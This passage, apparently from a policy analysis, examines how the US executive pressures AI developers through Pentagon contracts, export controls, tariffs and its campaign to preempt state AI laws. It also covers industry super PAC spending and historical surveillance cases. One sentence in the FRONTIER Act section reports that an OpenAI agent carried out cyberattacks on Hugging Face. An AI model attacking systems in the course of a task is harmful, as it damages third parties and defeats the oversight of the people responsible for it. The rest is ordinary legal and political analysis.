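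The commissions could also discourage criticism. Military law forbids commissioned officers to use contemptuous words about the president, but it applies to reservists only while they are on duty, which is a small part of the year for a part-time adviser. It also does not bind their employers. The social effect may be larger, since an executive who has sworn an oath and put on a uniform might find it awkward to lead a public dispute with the Pentagon. But four people are too few to explain how whole companies behave, and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms even though none of the four officers worked there.

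### Chips, tariffs and government shareholdings

The executive's decisions about chips affect every AI developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. Nvidia, the main supplier, needs licenses to export its advanced chips to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for licenses. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received a 25% share.

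Tariff exemptions also tie AI companies to the administration. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those imported for American data centers. Without the exemption, a company importing $10 billion of these chips would owe $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the ceiling of a Pentagon award. A president can narrow the exemption much faster than Congress could pass a law.

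The government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The shares give officials limited control, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The pressure on Intel came before the deal, while the company was waiting for money that the executive branch could delay.

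Much of this affects AI developers indirectly. If the executive withheld export licenses from Nvidia, for example, the company would have less money to guarantee projects such as OpenAI's Ohio campus. Export controls can also affect a developer directly, as in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to shut down two models. The executive can use these controls even against a developer that has no contract, lease or other favor to lose.

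### Objections from companies with government business

The companies regard public service and national defense as legitimate aims. In GSA's announcement of the September 2026 deal, Altman said that giving public servants good AI tools can make government more efficient, strengthen cybersecurity and "improve the services people rely on". Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal business, described the company's Pentagon award as part of a long collaboration "to advance national security". Using AI to help a health department answer letters faster doesn't threaten anyone's liberty, and most government work is closer to that than to mass surveillance.

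Companies also argue that working inside government lets them influence how agencies use AI. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic kept its two restrictions for most of a year, and OpenAI obtained stronger language on surveillance. But OpenAI did so only after public protests, and Anthropic lost its place when it insisted on its restrictions. Companies working inside government seem to have the most influence on matters that officials do not feel strongly about.

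Several companies have objected in public while doing business with the government. In August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized a standard clause that GSA had proposed for AI contracts, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause in the fall, and some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). These complaints, which concerned contract terms and were made through a process that had invited them, show that contractors do not fear every disagreement.

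The Pentagon agreement did not stop Amodei from criticizing the administration. In January 2026, while it was still in force, he condemned the decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. In a memo to employees on February 27, the day of the exclusion, he blamed the exclusion partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. This was his own explanation, written in anger, and the D.C. Circuit later disagreed with it.

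Elon Musk's experience suggests that an administration may keep doing business with a company whose owner has quarreled with the president if the government needs what the company supplies. In June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Five weeks later the Pentagon gave xAI its award. Musk was not a typical critic, since he had been one of Trump's most important supporters and the government relied on SpaceX to launch its satellites and astronauts.

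Silence is harder to interpret, because a company that says nothing may agree with the government. The best clue is the reason a company gives when it does decline something. When Google left the drone swarm contest, it cited a lack of resources rather than its ethics review. It did so almost two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so fear of a similar punishment is unlikely to fully explain its answer.

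## The campaign to override state AI laws

President Trump and much of the AI industry want one national set of AI rules to replace separate state laws. State governments do not answer to the president, so they can regulate an AI company even when the administration would prefer not to. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a tracking firm cited by S&P Global. California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically about the dangers of the most capable models.

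### How a statute differs from an executive order

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify which state laws a statute preempts. If it doesn't, a court may still find a conflict, for example because a company cannot obey both laws at once. An agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them.

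Congress can make its rule a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal statute requires an AI developer to have one outside audit a year, and a state requires two. The state can enforce its requirement if the federal rule is a floor, but the developer needs only one audit if it is a ceiling.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot cancel a state law. But the president can tell the Justice Department to sue states, tell other departments to attach conditions to grants, and press regulators to reinterpret existing laws. A preemption statute moves decisions about AI from state legislatures to Congress, while an order that works moves them to officials who answer to the president and can choose which states to pursue.

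### The moratorium the Senate removed

The first attempt was legislative. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted for removal once it was clear he had lost.

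Amodei had argued against the moratorium in The New York Times and called for a federal transparency standard instead. Other parts of the industry kept working for preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's later election spending as a response to the Senate's decision.

### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and that some state laws force developers to put "ideological bias" into their models. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the meantime, the order gave the agencies several ways to act against state laws:

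- Lawsuits: the attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- A list of targets: the Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws.
- Funding: states with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Departments also had to consider making other grants conditional on a state's not passing such a law, or agreeing not to enforce it.
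- Agency rules: the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that the task force can use any legal argument the Justice Department can come up with. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI, from the bill that White House advisers had to draft for Congress, but not from the task force's lawsuits.

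The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created to extend internet access. *New BEAD*, a post on the industry blog POTs and PANs, reports that more than $20 billion of the program's $42.45 billion was left for other purposes after the administration cut construction funding. States could lose this remainder under the order. Lawfare notes that the order relies on the parts of the BEAD statute about approving states' plans and using the funds. Those provisions are weak support for a condition about AI, because the Supreme Court generally requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly.

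But the threat has worked without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* reported that AI bills in Louisiana stalled in May 2026 after the White House threatened the state's funding. According to the same article, the administration still hadn't explained what made an AI law "onerous", although it had expected to publish guidance on March 11. The delay may have helped the administration, since a legislature that doesn't know which AI laws will cost it money has a reason to avoid passing any.

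The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He defied it for months, criticized AI money while running for the state Senate, and won his race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

The administration has also joined companies in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President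 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, but xAI and the administration got much of what they wanted without having to prove their case.

Minnesota still banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of people's intimate parts, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

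On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he ruled against the company mainly because it had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favored the state. The ruling leaves the constitutional question largely open, but the ban remains in force despite opposition from both xAI and the federal government.

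### EPIC's argument against preemption by the executive

EPIC has challenged each of the administration's moves. Four days after the order, its director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". On July 1 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law."

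Butler is right about the president, because an order to federal agencies does not bind a state. EPIC's claim about the FTC is a little too broad, because courts can find that a state law conflicts with the statute the FTC enforces. But a policy statement only gives the commission's opinion on whether there is a conflict.

That opinion also depends on the administration's doubtful theory that a ban on discriminatory results may force a model to produce false ones, which would deceive customers and so break federal law. But a company can often avoid discrimination without deceiving anyone. If a program that ranks job applicants stops using their home addresses, its rankings may change without becoming false.

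EPIC's argument is therefore strong in court, but it is less useful to a state that would rather change its law than risk a lawsuit or losing broadband money. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

### The bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its own proposals on March 20, 2026, again asking for a "minimally burdensome" standard. EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress has not enacted them.

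On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They argued that a law on such an important technology would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development and, in return, required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that developers would also have been required to report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

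The draft offered far more than the 2025 moratorium, which had imposed no requirements on companies. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

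Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Its preemption was narrower than the June draft's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would preempt state rules for developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed the preemption at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. The summary gives no date on which the preemption would end.

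The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size. A company with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pass an independent audit every year. A company with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion over the same period would also need a federally licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously. Each violation could cost $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the law.

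Charlie Bullock, who had criticized the Pentagon contracts, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that does not quote any AI company.

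In September, after an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other House members urged House leaders to act on AI bills immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On November 19, Trahan called for the bill to set minimum standards and leave stronger state laws in force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress.

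By December 2026, Congress had not preempted any state AI law. The executive order and the threats based on it had changed what some states did, but the administration had not yet won a ruling barring a state from enforcing its AI law.

### What the companies want

OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal rules, but it also works with states, and it asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent if OpenAI cares more about who writes the rules than where they come from. That would explain why the company accepts regulation in principle while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a campaign against state laws. But Brockman's donations are personal, so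 they don't prove what OpenAI's policy is.

Anthropic wants to keep state AI laws unless Congress overrides them with an adequate national law. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy.

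xAI has shown its position mainly through its lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, months before the Senate vote. The companies' federal lobbying reports are less informative than these statements, because the law requires them to list the issues they lobbied on and the money they spent, but not which side they took.

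Companies may support regulation partly out of self-interest. A developer that already tests its models carefully loses little if the law makes its competitors do the same, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than startups. That advantage over startups matters little for the FRONTIER Act's heavier requirements, which apply only to companies that spend at least a billion dollars on AI.

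### The super PACs

Supporters and opponents of state regulation have both built networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
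| What it wants | Light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

Anthropic made its gift on the condition that Public First's nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. This separates the company from particular campaigns, but a gift for policy work can still free other donors' money for elections. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who analyzed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, helps lead Public First, so his analysis concerned a company whose president funds the opposing network.

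The networks disagree less than their spending suggests. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both support some safeguards, especially for children, and their positions on preemption are not complete opposites.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in funds and commitments. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The election filings show less. Citation Needed, which tracks money from the technology industry, counted $75.1 million in industry contributions to the main super PAC, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values.

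Some of this money is hard for voters and reporters to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

### The 2026 primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one race for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, while Public First and its allies spent considerably more supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

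The legislator Leading the Future wanted to punish lost his primary, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. The group may not have caused Bores's defeat. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the money turned a crowded local primary into national news and raised his profile, and he came a close second. Bores said afterward that the result showed AI had become a major political issue.

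Results elsewhere were mixed. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination for a House seat. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost despite heavy spending. By late June, after 35 elections, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

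American Mission spent $260,000 supporting Obernolte in May, shortly before he released the draft with the three-year freeze, according to an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Obernolte had worked on AI policy long before then, and his later bill would impose audits and large fines on the network's allies, so the spending looks more like support for a friendly incumbent than payment for particular legislative text.

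### The midterm elections

The networks became more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two of its super PACs used to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

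Most Republicans in close races lost, whether their money came from Leading the Future or Public First. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centers contributed to their victories. Many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway, so their losses do not prove that AI money harmed candidates. Wins in safe seats are equally weak evidence that the money helped.

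AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was not working. But Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million left, and part of its strategy is to make legislators worry that it will target them as it did Bores. That worry could influence votes in Congress without changing who wins elections.

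### Whether preemption enlarges executive power

People who fear an alliance between AI companies and the president can cite the Minnesota case to show what states would lose from preemption. The Justice Department took xAI's side, so nobody could expect it to enforce similar rules against the company, but Minnesota's attorney general can. If Congress preempted such laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, the public would depend mainly on federal officials to restrain AI companies while those officials were also buying the companies' models and asking them for favors.

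State transparency laws can also expose federal policy. The administration keeps its testing of unreleased models largely secret. If a state requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report an incident, the public may learn of a danger that federal officials knew about but preferred not to discuss. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish some of the same information, but would exempt the outside assessments sent to the Commerce Department from public records requests, according to PolicyRisk.

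It would also give the secretary of commerce a new power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could stop a company from developing the model, using it internally or selling it. A provisional order could last 45 days, compared with the 18 days that the Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. In that time, an administration could seriously damage a company it disliked.

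But Congress would write the law, and could use it to bind the executive as well as the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give reasons, send each order to Congress and lift the order once the danger had passed. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The letter Anthropic received in June had none of these protections.

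The bill would also forbid federal officials to use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have stopped the June letter, because officials could have said they were protecting the technology from foreign rivals. Still, it would be one of the few laws to limit the executive's considerable informal power over AI companies.

A single national rule may also restrain companies more than the state laws it replaces. It would apply to a developer wherever it was based, and a company could not lobby against it one legislature at a time. Continuous assessment by an outside body with access to internal records would probably reveal more than a safety plan the company writes about itself. But this argument depends on enforcement. A new under secretary, appointed by the secretary of commerce, would write the detailed rules and license the assessors, so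 an administration friendly to the industry could weaken both. State attorneys general could sue over violations, but they couldn't make up for weak federal rules.

State laws are also a limited check on the federal government's own use of AI. The Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal agencies, so California could not forbid the Pentagon from using a model for surveillance. The FRONTIER Act would not forbid it either, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". Neither state law nor the Act would settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

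The claim that preemption enlarges executive power is therefore most convincing for the December 2025 order. Under it, the administration decides which state laws are acceptable and enforces its opinion with money that Congress approved for broadband. xAI benefited directly when the Justice Department supported its lawsuits. For the rest of the industry, the order mainly discourages new state laws while companies lobby for a federal statute. The claim is much weaker for the FRONTIER Act. It would be weaker still if the act included Trahan's floor, because states could then go further whenever they thought federal rules were too lax.

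A floor would be hard to enact while Trump is president, because it would preserve many of the differences between states that his order was meant to remove. He could veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

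## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases below, the executive eventually got what it wanted, either from the company it had asked or from another one.

| Case | What the executive wanted | What the company did | Means | Did another supplier fill the gap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Analysis of drone footage | Google finished its contract and did not seek another | Refusal, under staff pressure | Yes, Palantir | The program continued and grew |
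| Police contractors, 2025 | Exceptions for surveillance, according to two officials | Anthropic refused | Usage policy | Unknown; some had no other leading model with the right clearance | Probably a delay |
| Anthropic's Pentagon contract, 2026 | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic refused | Contract terms, public speech, lawsuits | Yes, OpenAI, xAI and Google | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and replaced Claude in about seven months |
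| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | "All lawful uses" | OpenAI accepted, with limits | Contract language, safety stack | Not needed | The Pentagon got the models; no outsider has tested the limits |
| Google's and xAI's Pentagon contracts, 2026 | "All lawful uses" | Both accepted | No known power to block a lawful use | Not needed | The Pentagon got the models |
| Drone swarm contest, 2026 | Voice control for drones | Google withdrew | Refusal, after an ethics review | Yes, several companies stayed in | The contest went on |
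| Export controls, June 2026 | No foreign access to two models | Anthropic shut both down and objected | Public speech | Not relevant | The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had made promises |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A limited release | OpenAI agreed | Voluntary cooperation | Not needed | The limits ended in early July |
| Cryptography, late 2026 | A pause in research | Three companies reportedly paused | Voluntary cooperation | None known | The methods remain secret |
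| State AI laws, 2025–2026 | National rules in place of state ones | xAI sued two states; Anthropic funded opponents of preemption | Lawsuits, political money | Not relevant | Some states retreated; Congress did not act |

### The conditions that decide the outcome

A company's refusal matters most when no other supplier can do the work. A supplier needs a good enough model, the right security clearances, and a system that already runs where the agency works. In January 2026, the Pentagon had only Claude on its classified networks. By May, it had agreements with eight companies for those networks, though some of them mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a reason to find substitutes, so a sole supplier may be able to use that position only once.

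When a company refuses the executive, its technical lead determines how much the executive loses by going elsewhere. Officials thought Claude's rivals were only slightly behind and accepted the loss. They were less willing to give up Mythos. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos by April, even though the agency belongs to the department that had excluded Anthropic.

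A product can also be hard to remove without being the best. TechNet and three other trade associations said that companies use Claude to write code that goes into other software, and that these companies often cannot tell afterward which lines Claude helped write and cannot cleanly remove them. The associations wanted Anthropic to win, and the Pentagon did manage to replace Claude, but their description of the burden on contractors is plausible. That burden gave Anthropic allies in court, but it gave the company little leverage over the Pentagon because most of it fell on contractors.

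Whether a company can enforce its refusal depends on how much control it has over the running system. Anthropic had almost no control over the version of Claude that the Pentagon was already using, but it did control later versions. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court's observation that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The court counted this control against Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" how the company might use it, according to Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI if it ever used its own safeguards to block something the Pentagon considered lawful.

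The legal consequences of refusing have become much more serious since 2018, when Google lost only the chance of further work on Maven. Judge Henderson, who took the narrower view of the law in her D.C. Circuit dissent, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The trade associations predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. If enough of them left, those that remained would be harder to replace and could refuse more easily. There is little sign of companies leaving so far, since eight signed up within ten weeks of Anthropic's exclusion.

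Outside support has done more to protect companies than to preserve their restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and struck down the broadest measures against Anthropic, but it could not make the Pentagon accept the company's terms. Google's staff ended the company's role in Maven when the contract was small and Google had little to lose by refusing. They failed in 2026, when the contract was larger and Google had more to lose. Protests by OpenAI's customers and staff produced tighter wording on surveillance, probably because OpenAI could offer it without losing the contract.

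### A model with four suppliers

Suppose four companies each have a suitable model, and each refuses a particular use with probability one half, whatever the others do. The executive cannot get a model for that use only if all four refuse, which has a chance of ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in sixteen. With one company the chance would be one in two, and with eight it would be one in 256.

Suppose the executive approaches the four companies in turn and punishes the first one for refusing. Even if the first company never changes its mind, the punishment may make the others less likely to refuse. If it lowers each of the other three companies' chance of refusing from one half to one fifth, the chance that all four refuse falls to ½ × ⅕ × ⅕ × ⅕, or one in 250.

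Punishment can work even if a court later rules it illegal. Google signed its classified contract in April 2026, four months before the California court's final ruling for Anthropic. The model explains the other two contracts less well. xAI agreed before the Pentagon had punished anyone. OpenAI signed on the day of the exclusion, when it knew about the threat but could not yet have seen most of the consequences.

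Coordination has the opposite effect. If each of the other three companies copies the first company's decision nine times out of ten, each company still refuses half the time, but the chance that all four refuse rises to ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%. The chance that all four accept rises by the same amount, so coordination helps only if the companies coordinate on refusing.

An explicit agreement among competitors to turn away a customer could violate antitrust law. Employees face fewer obstacles to acting together, and staff from OpenAI and Google jointly supported Anthropic in court. A statute would be more effective than either, because if Congress banned a use, every supplier would have the same reason to refuse it and none could win business by accepting.

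Coordination still fails if one supplier almost always says yes, because all four can't refuse more often than the most willing company does. If that company turns down one request in twenty, the executive will find a supplier at least 95% of the time, however firm the other three are. For someone worried about military surveillance, the policy of the least restrictive company able to do the work therefore matters more than that of the strictest.

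Real companies do not decide at random, and they can restrain the executive in ways other than refusal. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's term and says it can still block some uses. If that is true, the executive can find a willing supplier and still not get everything it asked for.

### When a refusal only causes delay

A refusal by the leading supplier can slow the executive down even if every other supplier accepts. Rivals need time to match the leader, and the agency needs time to move its work. Both can happen at the same time, so the delay is roughly the longer of the two. If rivals catch up in three months but moving takes seven, the agency waits about seven months.

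Replacing Claude took seven months, probably mainly because of the work of switching systems, since rival models were close behind Claude when the switch began. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the transition, so it did not go without AI. Only the two uses the contract prohibited had to wait, assuming officials honored the contract while they still depended on Claude.

A delay has the same effect as a refusal when the executive needs something by a certain date. An agency that wants to identify the people at next week's demonstration gains nothing from a model that arrives in the spring. A delay also gives Congress, the courts and the press time to react, but only if they know about the plan. If the program is secret, seven months may pass without any of them reacting.

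### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

Technology companies had faced similar choices before. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode without the phone erasing its data. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that gives courts a general power to issue orders in support of their authority.

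Apple refused. It argued that the software would endanger the security of other iPhones and that the law did not allow the government to make a company create it. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. A week later, it said it had succeeded, and it dropped the case. Apple delayed the FBI by about six weeks, and no higher court ruled on the dispute.

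The FBI found another supplier, as the Pentagon later did. The FBI may have overstated how much it needed Apple. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that FBI staff had not tried every alternative before the government told the court that it needed Apple's help.

Refusing was much safer for Apple than for Anthropic. The government had to ask a judge before it could compel Apple, and Apple could argue its case without first losing anything. No agency banned iPhones in response to its refusal. Anthropic had to sue after the government had acted, and waited almost six months for a final ruling from the trial court. Both companies said they were protecting people other than the customer making the demand, but only Anthropic depended on that customer's approval to keep its business with other military contractors.

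### Telephone companies after 2001

Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush approved a secret program in which the NSA intercepted calls and emails between people in the United States and people abroad, without warrants, when it believed that one party had links to terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required a court's approval for such surveillance, but major telephone companies helped the NSA without that approval.

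Asking carriers for help was a much older practice. According to The Intercept's *History of US Surveillance Shows Need for New Limits* (2015), US agencies obtained telegrams from companies after the First World War because "the government simply asked". *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* attributes the growth of such arrangements after 2001 partly to a political climate that had favored privatization since the end of the Cold War.

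USA Today reported in 2006 that the phone carrier Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, while larger companies had provided theirs. The NSA's collection went on, but Qwest's refusal protected its customers' records because no other carrier held them.

Telephone companies that hold different people's data cannot replace one another, so if half of them refuse, the government may lose about half the records. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products, so if half of them refuse, the government can get what it needs from the rest. Qwest's refusal left its customers better off, but Anthropic's does not protect an American whose location data the Pentagon analyzes with another company's model.

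The New York Times revealed the interception program in December 2005, four years after it had started. Customers then sued the carriers, so having cooperated was a legal risk until Congress gave the companies immunity in July 2008. The executive can therefore encourage cooperation by protecting companies that help it as well as by punishing those that refuse, although in this case it needed Congress to provide the protection.

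### Rozenshtein's surveillance intermediaries

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, presents the Apple case as one example of a wider check on government surveillance. Surveillance intermediaries are companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold most people's communications and data. Government surveillance relies on their cooperation, and they can restrain it by insisting on full legal procedure, fighting orders in court, designing products that they cannot unlock themselves, and lobbying for new laws.

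This resistance makes surveillance slower and more likely to follow the law, but not rare. *Developments in the Law* (2018) reports that in six months of 2017, Google received 16,823 requests concerning 33,709 accounts and produced at least some information for about 80% of the requests. That figure gives little indication of how many requests Google narrowed, or how many requests agencies never sent because they expected a refusal.

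Rozenshtein's account fits best when a company controls something the executive cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic's reported refusals of requests from police contractors nearly fit, because some of those contractors had no other leading model with top secret clearance. OpenAI's safety stack would also fit if it works as the company says. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits less well because the department already had the data and could choose among several models to analyze it.

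The law also protects the two kinds of company differently. An intermediary can often demand a warrant or court order before it hands over a customer's messages. A supplier has only its contract, and the government, as its customer, can insist on a new one. When the Pentagon announced Anthropic's designation, Rozenshtein told Lawfare that he had spent the weekend reading procurement law, which his work on surveillance had not required him to master. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

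Depending on companies can also make the executive stronger. Samuel argues in *The New Writs of Assistance* that the government gains far more capacity for surveillance if it can secure their help. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler of Fordham Law School discussed their draft paper, which applies the idea of an intermediary to immigration enforcement. Palantir stands between the state and people's data, like the companies Rozenshtein describes, but it builds the government's tools and has much less reason to obstruct their use.

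### Deeks's secrecy surrogates

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes about secret programs in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020). Citizens rely on surrogates, mainly congressional committees, courts, whistleblowers and leakers, to watch these programs for them. Deeks finds all of these surrogates unreliable. Committees often lack the incentive or experience to challenge the intelligence agencies, judges defer to claims of secrecy, and leakers usually break the law. She adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies to the list.

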